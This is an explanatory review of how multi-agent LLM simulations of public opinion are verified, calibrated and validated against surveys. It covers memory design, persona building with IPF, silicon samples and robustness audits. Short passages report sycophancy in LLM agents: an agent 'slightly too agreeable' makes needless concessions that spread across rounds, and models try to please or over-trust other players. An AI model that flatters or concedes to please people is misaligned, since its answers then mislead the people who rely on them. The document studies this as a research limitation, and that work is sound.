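# Validating and calibrating multi-agent LLM simulations against opinion surveys

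## What a multi-agent LLM simulation is, and what it means to validate one

A multi-agent LLM simulation is a computer model of a group of people. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generates each member's words and decisions. The members, or agents, affect one another. For example, one agent posts a message, and another reads it and may answer. Researchers use these simulations to study how opinions spread and change, usually to draw conclusions about a real population. Validating a simulation means checking whether it justifies those conclusions, and for opinions the obvious way is to compare it with a survey.

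### How such a simulation runs

Suppose a researcher simulates 100 agents discussing a proposed congestion charge on a social network. The researcher first writes a persona for each agent, describing the person it represents. One might be a 54-year-old electrician who lives in the suburbs, drives to work, votes irregularly and thinks the city council wastes money. The researcher also sets who follows whom. Before the discussion starts, the researcher asks all 100 agents a survey question about the charge, and 45 support it.

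A scheduling program then picks the electrician and assembles a prompt, the text that goes into the LLM. The prompt contains the persona, the latest posts from the accounts this agent follows, some of its earlier experiences, and an instruction to post, reply, share or stay silent. The program reads an action from the text the LLM returns, places any new post in the followers' feeds, adds the event to the agent's memory and goes on to the next agent. After, say, 30 rounds, the researcher repeats the survey question and counts again. If 62 agents now support the charge, the group outcome is a rise of 17 points.

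That is one run, a complete execution from start to finish. An LLM picks its words partly at random, so a second run from the same starting point may end at 51. A single run with 100 agents therefore gives one observation of the collective outcome, even if the agents write thousands of posts.

Memory takes most of the engineering. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, built a design that many later simulations borrow. They populated a small game town with 25 agents, each of which began as one paragraph of description. Everything an agent did or observed afterwards went into a "memory stream", a growing list of time-stamped sentences. The list soon becomes too long for a prompt, so the program scores every entry and passes on only the highest:

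score = (w₁ × recency) + (w₂ × importance) + (w₃ × relevance)

Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for each game hour since the program last retrieved the memory, which leaves about 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week. The LLM rates importance from 1 to 10; it gave cleaning a room a 2 and asking a crush out on a date an 8. Relevance measures how close the memory's text is in meaning to the current situation. Park and colleagues rescaled all three scores to run from 0 to 1 and gave each a weight of 1. When the importance scores of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a game day, the program prompted the LLM to draw broader conclusions from those events and added these "reflections" to the stream.

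None of these numbers comes from a study of human memory. The electrician's reply to a post about the charge depends on which few of several hundred memories the score selects, so changing a weight can change how the debate goes. Words such as "remember" and "decide" are shorthand throughout, as Park and colleagues say of their own usage, for what the program does with stored sentences, a scoring rule and a text generator.

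In the town's best-known episode, a user gave one agent the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. Over two game days, the agents passed the invitation to one another, and five of them arrived at the café on time. Park and colleagues were testing whether the behaviour was believable. They did not try to establish whether a real town would behave that way.

### From Schelling's checkerless segregation to talking agents

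The idea of simulating a society from its individuals is much older than LLMs. Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, placed 35 stars and 35 zeros in a random line and assumed that each wanted at least four of its eight nearest neighbours to be its own kind. A discontented star moves to a spot where the mix suits it, which changes the mix for others and leads some of them to move too. Families in such a model would be happy with a 50–50 neighbourhood, yet they end up in enclaves where about 80 percent of the neighbours are of their own race, according to an account in American Scientist. Schelling concluded that "there is no simple correspondence of individual incentive to collective results". He also concluded that one usually cannot infer what residents wanted from the pattern of a segregated city.

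Agent-based models (ABMs), simulations in which group patterns arise from many individual agents following rules, descend from Schelling's exercise. The field gained its own journal in 1998 and a European association in 2003, and the US National Academy of Sciences held a colloquium on it between those dates. Conte and Paolucci (2014) recall in *On agent-based modeling and computational social science* that supporters at the time saw ABM as the flagship of a renewed social science, but they ask whether its decline had already begun.

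One problem was that modellers often made up the rules to suit the result they wanted to reproduce, and few checked them against anything. Heath, Hill and Ciarallo (2009) reviewed 279 published models in *A Survey of Agent-Based Modeling Practices (January 1998 to July 2008)*. Modellers had validated both the assumptions and the output in 35 percent of them, and neither in 29 percent. Among the social science models, the fully validated share was lower, at 27.9 percent. Only 15.8 percent of all the articles gave the location of the complete model.

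Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, write that agent-based modeling stalled after 2010. By their account, digital data had become plentiful, journals began to ask for models that agreed with the data, and attention shifted to a more statistical kind of computational social science. The stall was mainly within mainstream social science. Axtell and Farmer (2025), in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, report that the method's use is growing rapidly in many fields.

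LLMs have revived social simulation. Critics had long complained that rule-following agents were too crude to represent people and that simulations were poorly linked to data. Agents that can argue in full sentences answer the first complaint fairly well, but not the second. Larooij and Törnberg think LLMs may have made the second problem worse, because nobody can trace why a given prompt yields a given reply. The literature has still grown. For *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) searched one bibliographic database in August 2026 for work on LLMs and social or agent-based simulation, and found 1,258 distinct records since 2023. The platforms they describe include one with more than 10,000 agents.

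### Respondents who answer alone, and agents who interact

A second line of work, easily confused with the first, started at about the same time. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) simulated survey respondents rather than a society. They turned the recorded traits of each participant in the American National Election Studies, a long-running US survey, into a short first-person backstory, using traits such as race, gender, age, ideology, party and church attendance. They fed each backstory to GPT-3, an early LLM, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each candidate's name as the completion of a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for...".

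Across the whole sample, the tetrachoric correlation (a measure suited to pairs of two-way choices) between simulated and reported votes was 0.90 for the 2012 election, 0.92 for 2016 and 0.94 for 2020. For strong partisans it was 0.99 or higher, which is less surprising because the backstory named the person's party. For pure independents it was 0.31, 0.41 and 0.02 in the same three elections. Argyle and colleagues claimed that the distributions of simulated and real answers matched within groups, and expressly did not test whether the model could reproduce a particular individual's answer.

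Personas of this sort are called synthetic respondents or silicon samples. Their record since then is uneven. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies with mixed findings. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that samples from the much newer GPT-5.4 still diverged meaningfully from the human reference samples.

Even a perfect match with survey answers would be evidence only about where a discussion starts, not how it develops. A synthetic respondent answers one question at a time and never learns what anyone else said. For that reason, Larooij and Törnberg excluded the work of Argyle and colleagues from their review of generative simulations, which includes only studies in which an agent's behaviour depends on other agents or on the state of the system.

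In the congestion charge example, suppose 45 of the 100 agents support the charge at the start, the same share as in a survey of the city. In one version of the simulation, no agent changes its mind, and support ends at 45. In another, every agent adopts whichever view is more common in its feed, and support may well collapse because most feeds lean against the charge. Both versions fit the survey equally well on the first day. They differ in the rule for how one agent's post changes another's opinion. A survey taken at a single moment contains no information about that rule, so evidence for it has to come from people who influence one another.

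Interaction also changes how individual errors affect the group result. If 100 synthetic respondents each err a little, independently and in different directions, the errors largely cancel in the average. Once the agents read one another's posts, the errors are no longer independent. An LLM that is slightly too agreeable might shift a one-off poll by a point or two, but over 30 rounds, other agents read each needless concession and may be swayed by it. Taillandier and colleagues call this the "micro-to-macro validity gap", in which the limitations of single agents can grow, or pull everyone towards the same average character, until the group reaches a consensus that is an artefact of the model. They add that starting with demographically varied agents does not guarantee varied behaviour later. How often this happens, and how severely, has to be tested for each simulation.

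### What a probability survey measures

The survey results used for comparison also contain error. A probability survey selects respondents by chance, with every member of the population having a known, non-zero probability of selection. An opt-in web poll, which takes whoever volunteers, does not meet that condition. Chance selection introduces sampling error, because another draw would have reached other people and produced a slightly different figure. For a simple random sample of n people of whom a share p support the charge, the usual 95 percent margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 respondents and 45 percent support, that is 3.1 percentage points either way; for a subgroup of 100 it is nearly 10. Some kinds of people also answer surveys more readily than others, so pollsters weight the replies. If people under 30 make up 20 percent of the population but 10 percent of the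 respondents, each of their replies counts double. Weighting corrects imbalances in the traits it uses, but it usually widens the margin. It cannot correct for a badly worded question or for differences between the under-30s who replied and those who did not.

The survey figure is itself an estimate. If a simulation differs by eight points from the survey result for a subgroup of 100 respondents, sampling error in the survey could account for the whole gap. Adding more agents will not show whether it does, because the uncertainty is in the human data.

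### Verification, calibration and validation

These three words have settled meanings in simulation research, and a good deal of confusion comes from using one for another.

Verification means checking that the simulation does what its designer meant it to do. The designer of the congestion-charge network meant each agent to see only the accounts it follows. If a bug shows every post to every agent, the debate may still read well, and only inspecting the actual prompts will reveal the fault. Larooij and Törnberg recall that some findings of the older rule-based models turned out to result from software bugs.

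Calibration means adjusting a simulation, or its output, to agree with a chosen set of human data. The researcher might rewrite personas until initial support equals the survey's 45 percent, or tune how often the agents post. Agreement with that survey is then no evidence that the simulation is accurate, because the researcher made the adjustments to produce it.

Validation means testing the simulation against human data that was not used to build or calibrate it. With historical records, the standard method is to build the model on part of the data and test it on the rest, as Sargent (2012) describes in *Verification and validation of simulation models*. For the congestion charge, a researcher could calibrate the model on a January survey, freeze it, run it forward to June and compare the result with the same people's answers in June interviews.

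Even if a simulation matches data that wasn't used to fit it, its mechanism may still be wrong. Heath and colleagues give the example of a simulation of bugs that look for food and reproduce. A modeler could map the bugs' lifespan and birth rate onto the waiting times of a queue at a service counter and adjust the parameters until the numbers agree, but nobody would accept the bugs as a model of queueing. Heath and colleagues therefore require evidence for a model's assumptions as well as its output. Schelling similarly warns about inferring motives from aggregate patterns.

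Sargent's standard for how close the match must be is operational validity, which requires the output to have "a satisfactory range of accuracy for the model's intended purpose" across the domain in which people intend to use the model. A simulation can therefore be valid for one purpose and not another. If it gets average support right to within three points, it may be accurate enough to predict whether the charge would win a referendum, but useless for finding out whether debate widens the gap in opinion between suburbs and centre. It may also be valid for transport policy but not for immigration. Sargent recommends fixing the acceptable range before development starts or very early in it, because people who have already spent the budget are inclined to accept almost any error.

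He also distinguishes two errors. Rejecting a valid model is the builder's risk, and accepting an invalid one is the user's risk, which he insists on keeping small. LLM simulations are exposed to the user's risk. If the test assumes the model is valid and looks for evidence against it, three or four noisy runs will seldom supply enough evidence to reject it, so an invalid model can pass because the test is weak.

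Two further distinctions describe the kind of evidence a researcher offers. External validation uses something outside the model, such as survey data or the judgement of human readers, while internal validation examines the model's own coherence and behaviour. Subjective validation rests on somebody's judgement, and objective validation on a statistical or other formal comparison. Asking transport planners whether the simulated debate sounds right is external and subjective. Comparing the June forecast with the June survey, margin of error included, is external and objective. Varying the number of rounds and measuring how far final support moves is internal and objective; reading through the posts to see whether the electrician stays in character is internal and subjective. (Sargent uses "internal validity" more narrowly, for the amount of variation between repeated runs, so it pays to check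 which sense an author intends.)

Objective evidence is not always better. A researcher can show with sound statistics that simulated posts resemble real posts in vocabulary and length without learning anything about whether 17 percent of the city would change their minds.

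## Deciding what the simulation is meant to show

Suppose the simulated debate about the congestion charge ends with support up by 17 points. From the same runs, the researcher could claim that support might rise once residents start discussing the charge, that it rises because undecided residents hear more from supporters than from opponents, or that the council should pay for neighbourhood forums. Each claim is bolder than the last, and evidence good enough for the first would be too weak to justify spending public money. The researcher therefore has to choose the claim before building anything, because the claim determines which human data the simulation has to match and how closely.

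### Three claims from one echo chamber

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) distinguish exploratory probes, mechanism claims and policy claims. An exploratory probe uses a simulation to suggest a hypothesis or illustrate a possible outcome. A mechanism claim explains why a collective outcome occurs, and a policy claim predicts what an intervention would do. The more ambitious the claim, the more evidence they want that the result is robust, meaning that it holds under reasonable changes to the design.

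For example, in one of their own simulations, Ye and colleagues studied echo chambers, networks in which people interact mostly with those who already agree with them. Each of the 100 agents has a short biography and a stance, on a five-point scale, on whether governments should regulate advanced AI. A few agents have many connections and most have few, and each sees posts only from its direct neighbours. For 15 rounds, the active agents post, repost, reply or do nothing. One of the two outcomes is the weighted share of interactions between agents on the same side. Because the agents' stances are fixed, the simulation can show who interacts with whom but not whether those interactions make opinions more extreme, and Ye and colleagues limit their conclusions accordingly.

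A researcher using this simulation as an exploratory probe might report that an echo chamber can form even when nobody's opinion changes. The researcher should show that the result does not depend on one wording of the prompt, one model or one random seed (the number that fixes the program's random choices). The researcher does not need a survey yet, because the claim only proposes something to look for among real people.

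A mechanism claim might be that the echo chamber forms because like-minded users were already connected at the start. To test this, the researcher has to vary those initial connections while holding everything else fixed. When Ye and colleagues did so, the same-side share was 46 percent in the least sorted network and about 54 percent in the two more sorted ones. Real networks differ in how sorted they are, so this dependence shows where the claim applies. If rewriting the biographies as bullet points moved the share as much, that would be a flaw. Ye and colleagues call a change "context-relevant" when it alters a meaningful condition of the thing under study, and which changes qualify depends on the claim. Doubling the feed from five posts to ten also raised the same-side share, which is the finding if the claim is about platform design, but a rival influence the researcher has to report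 if the claim is about initial connections.

Stable aggregate results are not enough to support a claim about mechanism either. The same clusters may appear in every run while many agents end up in a different cluster each time. In that case, the process behind the pattern is not the steady one the claim describes.

All these checks take place inside the simulation. Ye and colleagues present them as a way to test whether a result is stable enough to be worth validating against reality. A claim about a mechanism among human users still needs human data, such as records of how often people reply to posts they disagree with.

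A policy claim might be that a platform should shorten its feeds to weaken echo chambers. It requires everything a mechanism claim does, and the simulation must also contain the intervention. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, point out that many real interventions work by changing what people see, what they can do or what they gain by it. If a simulation consists only of agents exchanging messages, the researcher may only be able to describe such a change in the prompt, and telling an agent that its feed is shorter is different from shortening the feed. The researcher also needs evidence that the simulation gets the size of a *change* right, ideally from an experiment in which a platform altered the feeds of some users and left the rest alone. A model can closely match the ordinary level of same-side interaction and still respond wrongly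 when the feed changes. Ye and colleagues ask for even stronger evidence where the stakes are high, as in public health or finance, and where few rules or theories constrain what the agents do.

### Measuring an opinion, forecasting an event

Anyone making a claim about public opinion also has to specify whether it concerns what people think or what will happen. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, a blog post for a graduate seminar on forecasting, asks whether a poll provides a forecast or a measurement. A forecast predicts a quantity that will exist later, such as the number of ballots for a candidate. A measurement has to correspond to something quantifiable that exists now, and "the percentage of likely voters who would vote for the candidate today" is much vaguer than a pile of ballots.

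If the city holds a referendum on the congestion charge in June, a simulation that predicts the result has succeeded as a forecast, even if nothing in it resembles a voter. Recht notes that many experts think presidential approval, economic growth and incumbency already predict elections well. A formula built on those would not be a measurement of opinion. If the council wants to know how residents feel about the charge, no later event will show whether the simulation was right. The researcher must first define "support", which could mean voting for the charge, putting up with it or being willing to pay it, because a survey can produce a different figure for each.

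LLMs forecast the results of experiments well. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Hewitt and colleagues (2024) that covered 70 preregistered experiments on representative US samples. GPT-4's predictions of the experimental effects scored 91 percent on a correlation measure adjusted for measurement error, and laypeople's scored 84 percent. Recht is baffled by the enthusiasm for silicon samples, but he calls LLMs excellent at prediction and cites new work by Eva Vivalt in which they predicted the outcomes of randomized trials published in 2026 with surprising accuracy. He thinks the academic disagreement is all about measurement and interpretation.

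The 2026 position paper *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* argues that at least three processes can produce the same distribution of outcomes, which is why accurate forecasts do not settle that disagreement. The model may retrieve a pattern from its training data, the agents may be playing the role that the prompt assigned them, or the pattern may emerge from their interaction. In the echo chamber, an agent described as opposing regulation might pass over a post in favour of it because of what its neighbours have been writing, because its persona implies hostility, or because the model was trained on many descriptions of echo chambers. The same-side share could be 54 percent in each case. The paper accepts simulations as a source of hypotheses and forecasts, but argues that researchers should state and test the assumptions that would single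 out one process before simulations can replace evidence from people.

This objection to mechanism claims is hard to answer. It is weaker against policy claims, because a council could reasonably act on a simulation that had correctly forecast the effects of 20 earlier road charges, even if nobody understood why it worked. But people tend to use simulations for policies without precedent, where no such record exists.

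### What researchers have checked so far

Larooij and Törnberg judge existing studies by three criteria. Purpose alignment requires researchers to validate the mechanism or outcome that the model is supposed to inform. For a simulation of how a feed algorithm affects users, that might be how often they share posts. External grounding requires human data or preregistered experimental benchmarks rather than an impression that the agents are believable. Robustness requires results from several runs and, where feasible, limited tests of how the key settings affect them. Larooij and Törnberg rightly call these criteria minimal. The criteria do not set how close a match must be, so a researcher still needs the acceptable range of error that Sargent wants fixed in advance.

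Larooij and Törnberg reviewed how 35 studies validated their simulations. They found the studies through a database search on 27 March 2025 and the reference lists of the papers it returned. Fifteen studies relied only on subjective checks, and 22 used such checks as their main evidence. About half included some objective comparison with outside data. The most common main check, used in 14 studies, was whether the output resembled a well-known social pattern, such as like-minded users clustering together. Twelve studies relied mainly on human or LLM judges and another twelve on human-generated data (some studies had more than one main check). In the worst cases, researchers asked an LLM whether its own output was plausible. Most studies reported a single run, which Larooij and Törnberg link to the cost of repeating runs.

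Yang and colleagues (2024) reproduced the herd effect on Reddit, in which early likes and dislikes sway later ones. Comparison with data showed that their agents followed the herd more readily than people did. Someone who judged the simulated threads only by whether they seemed realistic would have missed this difference.

One person classified all 35 studies, and nobody else checked the classifications. Larooij and Törnberg reply that sorting validation methods leaves little room for interpretation. That is reasonable for the counts, but deciding whether a check suits a study's purpose takes judgement, and a second reader would have helped with that. The bigger limitation is that the set ends in March 2025. According to *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026), a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 returned 4,200 results for that year alone. Many of those will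 not be simulations, but the 35 studies describe the early literature and may not describe current practice.

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, reviewed 21 papers from 2023 to 2025, chosen from leading AI conferences and for high citation counts. Fourteen compared the simulation with a human benchmark. All fourteen checked whether the average matched, but only nine checked whether the agents varied as much as people do. Seven of those nine found less variation, and none of the 21 papers claimed to match human variance. The review also found at least a partial sensitivity analysis in 20 of the 21 papers, which is hard to reconcile with a literature made up of single runs. The number is probably high partly because the review selected prominent papers. It is also high because the standard was low, since nine of the 20 varied only one thing.

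Validation is also thin in established social science journals, although the evidence there is mostly about using LLMs to measure social concepts, not to simulate people. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, screened 2,143 papers published in eight flagship journals between 2022 and September 2025. They found 27 in which researchers prompted an LLM to measure a social concept, with 50 measurement tasks in total. For eight tasks, the researchers reported no validation. Of the other 42, 28 had only one kind of check, usually a comparison with an accepted measurement of the same concept, such as labels assigned by people. In 29 of the 50 tasks, the researchers did not define the concept beyond a word or a short phrase.

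Only two of the 27 papers simulated survey respondents; the rest used the LLM mainly to label data. The counts therefore show what leading journals have accepted in papers that measure with LLMs, and provide little direct evidence about simulated societies. The missing definitions are still a warning for simulations. An LLM asked whether a post is "offensive" will apply some meaning of the word, but Desai and colleagues point out that nobody can trace that meaning to a scholarly tradition or an identifiable group of people. The same problem arises when an agent is asked whether it "supports" a congestion charge.

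### How far the claims may go

In their review, Larooij and Törnberg argue that agent-based models have been valuable to social science in two ways. Some match the world closely after careful calibration. Others, like Schelling's, are so simple that a reader can see how the individual rules lead to the collective result. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that LLM simulations have been neither accurate enough for the first use nor simple enough for the second, and so appear able to contribute "neither theoretical insights nor empirical findings".

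The point about accuracy describes research to date, and better validation could change it. The point about simplicity is more fundamental but somewhat overstated. A researcher who cannot explain why an agent wrote a given reply can still change one rule around the agents, keep the model fixed and observe what happens, as Ye and colleagues did with the initial connections. That yields causal knowledge about the simulated network. Applying it to people requires showing that they respond to their feeds roughly as the agents do, which is again a question of accuracy. Larooij and Törnberg soften their criticism at the end of their paper and suggest that the models may be most useful for prototyping ideas and early theorising.

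Anthis and colleagues arrive at much the same use from a more hopeful direction. They write mainly about simulated research participants, most of whom never meet one another, and they name five challenges, all of which they consider tractable:

- Diversity: LLM answers vary too little. In one game, each player picks a number from 11 to 20, receives that many points and gets 20 more for picking exactly one less than the opponent. LLMs almost always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices spread widely around a median of 17.
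- Bias: the model is systematically wrong about particular groups. Efforts to remove stereotypes can cause this too. A model that makes half of its simulated chief executives women is inaccurate if the study concerns the Fortune 500, where 90 percent of executives were men in 2024.
- Sycophancy: the model tries to please. GPT-4 trusts other players more than people do, which may be an example.
- Alienness: the model gets a human-looking result by an inhuman route. On personality tests, LLMs reproduce the broad patterns but go wrong on individual items.
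- Generalization: accuracy may fail in situations unlike those that researchers have already studied.

Anthis and colleagues propose specific remedies for problems with diversity, bias and sycophancy. A researcher can put a long interview with a real person into the prompt, train the model further on social science data, or ask the model to predict a person's answer as an expert would instead of playing the person. Anthis and colleagues concede that such methods may not overcome the problems of alienness and generalization, for which they look to better theory, repeated evaluation and more capable models. Calling those two problems "tractable" therefore expresses a hope, and simulating an untested policy depends on generalization more than on anything else.

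Anthis and colleagues argue that simulations can be used for exploratory research today because a false lead does little harm in a pilot study. This holds as long as somebody follows up the lead with human participants. But the argument overlooks missed leads, since a model that gives typical answers will tend to miss the odd reactions that exploratory research is meant to find. Anthis and colleagues note that Hewitt and colleagues did not report GPT-4's accuracy on the results that people had found hard to predict, which matter most for discovery. Exploration may well be the safest use of these simulations, but its usefulness is still largely unmeasured.

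Some critics argue that LLM agents are not human, so no amount of robustness can turn their output into evidence about people. Ye and colleagues reply that researchers already use simulations to test policies, that such uses should face the strictest audits, and that claims that survive deserve more weight than those that do not. This is sensible advice, but it does not really answer the critics, because supporting a claim about people requires a comparison with people, and a robustness test can only rule such a claim out.

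Wu and colleagues argue that what a simulation can show depends on how much its agents vary. Training rewards a language model for predicting common expressions, so its agents drift towards what they call an "average persona". In a game where people try to guess two thirds of the average guess, for example, human answers peak at 33, 50 and 66. GPT-4 reproduced the peaks but gave far fewer of the answers in between. If the average behaviour is right but the variation is too low, Wu and colleagues think a researcher can describe qualitative patterns in the group, but should be wary of exact proportions and should not interpret the path of any single agent. If the average is wrong as well, they consider the simulation's usefulness for understanding real societies seriously compromised.

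Of the 21 papers that Wu and colleagues reviewed, 18 already kept to qualitative claims about groups. But even a qualitative claim can be wrong if the simulated agents vary too little, as one of the threshold models they cite can show. Suppose each of 100 residents will publicly back the congestion charge once a certain number of others have done so, and these thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one resident at each. The resident at 0 starts, the resident at 1 follows, and eventually all 100 back the charge. Now suppose an LLM simulation gives the residents thresholds only from 45 to 54, with ten agents at each value. The average threshold is still 49.5, but nobody moves first, so support stays at zero. Wu and colleagues class tipping points among the questions that demand high variation, and they want researchers to match the validation to the question. For such questions, researchers therefore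 need to check the spread of the agents' behaviour against human data, even if they make only qualitative claims.

*Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, warns that unvalidated simulators are about to enter high-stakes work. It asks the field to consolidate before it expands, with shared benchmarks, open data and reproducible evaluation. Shared benchmarks would at least stop each team from choosing a test that its own model passes. But Larooij and Törnberg recall that specialists in agent-based modelling have long proposed common frameworks and that few modellers adopted them. They also observe that every model is tailored to its own purpose.

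Even a popular benchmark would support only claims similar to those it tests. In the blog post *Validating language models as study participants*, Hullman criticises researchers who replicate some human results with an LLM and then argue that it can stand in for people across a whole domain. A simulation that passed a benchmark on vaccine debates would still need to be validated on road charges. A council that has to make a decision this spring would probably learn more by interviewing a few hundred of its own residents before and after a real forum.

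## Building a population of agents from survey data

Before the simulated debate over the congestion charge can start, each of the 100 agents needs personal details, such as the suburban electrician's age, trade, car and low opinion of the council. Researchers draw these details from individual survey records, construct them from population totals, have an LLM write them, or collect them from real people in long interviews and questionnaires.

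### Starting from individual survey records

Many surveys publish microdata, a file with one row per respondent. The researcher can turn each row into a persona, as Argyle and colleagues did with American voters. Each agent's combination of attributes then comes from a real respondent, and the researcher can compare the two sets of answers person by person as well as on average.

If the pollsters give each reply from people under 30 double weight, the researcher should draw those survey rows with twice the probability. Otherwise the simulated city will have too few young people. Drawing 10,000 agents from 1,000 rows produces about ten copies of each respondent on average, but no new kinds of people.

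One survey also rarely covers everything a study needs. To simulate consumer confidence, *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) drew 5,000 households from a US survey of income and government benefits. It then added traits such as optimism and social trust at the rates found among people with similar characteristics in the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running US survey of attitudes. Combining surveys this way loses information. Suppose people in debt are less trusting than others of the same age and education. If one survey recorded only debt and the other only trust, the simulated households will not show this link.

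Existing microdata cost little and are often free for research. Each attribute added to a persona makes the respondent easier to identify, because a village may have only one 54-year-old electrician. Sending the records to a commercial LLM also shares them with another company, which the archive's terms may forbid. Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, avoided sharing their records of older Europeans by running an LLM locally.

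### Fitting a population to known totals

Many cities have no microdata, only published aggregate figures such as the share of adults in each age group and the share with a degree. If the researcher draws each attribute separately, some agents will have combinations of attributes that make no sense. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who earns $500,000 a year and cannot afford health insurance.

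Iterative proportional fitting (IPF) deals with this by rescaling a table until it matches the known totals. The starting table, called the seed, shows how often the attributes occur together and might come from an older survey or a neighbouring city. Suppose the seed has 50 young people, 40 without a degree and 10 with one, and 50 old people, 30 without a degree and 20 with one. The city's published totals, per 100 adults, are 45 young, 55 old, 65 without a degree and 35 with one.

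The first step corrects age. The seed has 50 young people and the city 45, so the researcher multiplies both young cells by 45/50, and both old cells by 55/50. The ages are now right, but the table has 69 people without a degree and 31 with. The second step therefore multiplies the two no-degree cells by 65/69 and the two degree cells by 35/31. That pushes the ages slightly off again, to 44.1 young and 55.9 old, and the researcher goes back to the first step. The errors shrink quickly:

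| | Young, no degree | Young, degree | Old, no degree | Old, degree | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 40 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 2.67 |
| After correcting age | 36 | 9 | 33 | 22 | 2.67 |
| After correcting education | 33.9 | 10.2 | 31.1 | 24.8 | 2.67 |
| After a second round | 34.5 | 10.4 | 30.5 | 24.6 | 2.67 |
| Final table | 34.6 | 10.4 | 30.4 | 24.6 | 2.67 |

The odds ratio in the last column measures how strongly age and education are associated. In the seed, there are 40/10 = 4 young people without a degree for each one with a degree. Among old people, the same ratio is 30/20 = 1.5. Dividing 4 by 1.5 gives an odds ratio of 2.67. Correcting age multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by the same number, so neither fraction changes. Correcting education multiplies both fractions by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The association between age and education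 therefore stays as it was in the seed, no matter how many rounds the researcher runs.

This is useful if the seed is right. But suppose age and education are unrelated in the real city. Then 35 percent of the 45 young adults in every 100 adults have degrees, which is 15.75 young graduates, compared with 10.4 in the fitted table. The simulation is missing about a third of the city's young graduates, even though all four totals match. If young graduates are the main supporters of the congestion charge, simulated support will start too low. An empty cell in the seed also stays empty, since multiplying zero by anything gives zero.

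SocioVerse2, a simulation platform Zhang and colleagues released in September 2026, uses IPF on a large scale. A researcher states the target totals, and the platform finds the collection of personas that best covers the requested attributes. It samples from that collection, fills gaps by matching people to similar records in other collections, and reweights the result with IPF. If an attribute is still missing, the platform generates it from the rest of the persona and records that it did so. Finally, it gives each agent a written profile and a starting state, such as an initial opinion.

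About 97 percent of the 10.4 million searchable personas come from real accounts on X and RedNote, a Chinese social network. An LLM assigned their demographic labels, with human review. IPF keeps the associations in these data, just as it kept the 2.67. If the LLM tended to label people who write about university as young, the platform's data would contain a false link between age and education, and fitting to census totals would preserve it.

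Zhang and colleagues base their claim of representativeness on the fitting step, so it covers only the attributes that a study has aligned, and they ask users to report which ones those were. Groups defined by disability or sexual orientation, for example, may remain under-represented. One of the persona collections matches real totals only one variable at a time, and its makers say it represents no real population. Another consists of LLM-written descriptions without demographic fields, so the platform never uses it to match a distribution. When the targets include people whom no collection contains, the researcher can accept artificial respondents, labelled as such, or leave the group out and report the gap. Zhang and colleagues say it is an open question whether a persona decides as the real person would.

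Published totals are easy to obtain and reveal almost nothing about individuals. The privacy risk comes from the seed data, which describe individual people. SocioVerse2 supplies demographic labels and statistical profiles without the original posts, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a detailed enough combination of attributes might still identify someone.

### Letting an LLM write the personas

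An LLM can generate a thousand residents in an afternoon, at almost no cost and without using anyone's private data, but they will be a particular sort of resident.

Li and colleagues used six open models to generate about a million personas of four kinds, each with more LLM-generated detail than the last. The first kind had only age, sex, race and state, drawn jointly from a census table with no LLM involved. For the second, an LLM chose attributes such as income and occupation from fixed lists. For the third, it added open-ended attributes such as politics and leisure, and for the fourth, it wrote a free description. The researchers then had the personas vote in the 2024 presidential election. When Llama 3.1 70B both supplied the details and cast the votes, the census-only personas came closest to the real result, and each addition moved the electorate further left until the Democrats won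 every state.

The same drift appeared for 2016 and 2020, whose results were probably in the training data. It also appeared when one model wrote the personas and a different one answered, so the answering model alone cannot be responsible. The wording of the personas suggests a cause, since they were full of words such as "love", "proud" and "community" and hardly mentioned hardship. A simulated city built from such personas would have few residents who worry about affording a congestion charge.

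The direction of the bias depends on the model. Yi-34B, tested separately, leaned clearly to the right. All these models are at least two years old, and newer ones may write less cheerful biographies. A researcher can check a given model by running the survey question on the same agents with and without the invented text. If adding the text moves the answers away from the human data, it should be left out.

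### Interviewing people to build their twins

A digital twin is a synthetic respondent built from the detailed data of one real, identifiable participant. The best-known set comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They recruited 1,052 US adults, each of whom talked with an AI interviewer for about two hours. The interview script came from the American Voices Project, a sociological study, and covered topics from participants' life stories to their views on current issues.

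The interviewer read out each scripted question in a synthetic voice and transcribed the answer. An LLM then chose whether to move on or ask a follow-up, within a time limit for each question. For example, if someone mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire, it might ask about favourite trails. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. Participants also answered the GSS and a personality questionnaire, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, to measure how consistent their responses were.

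Making the twin takes no further training. The program puts the whole transcript and up to four survey questions into the prompt and tells the LLM to answer as that person. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. To keep the test fair, Park and colleagues checked all 54,694 pairings of GSS and interview questions and removed 27 GSS questions that the interview had more or less covered already.

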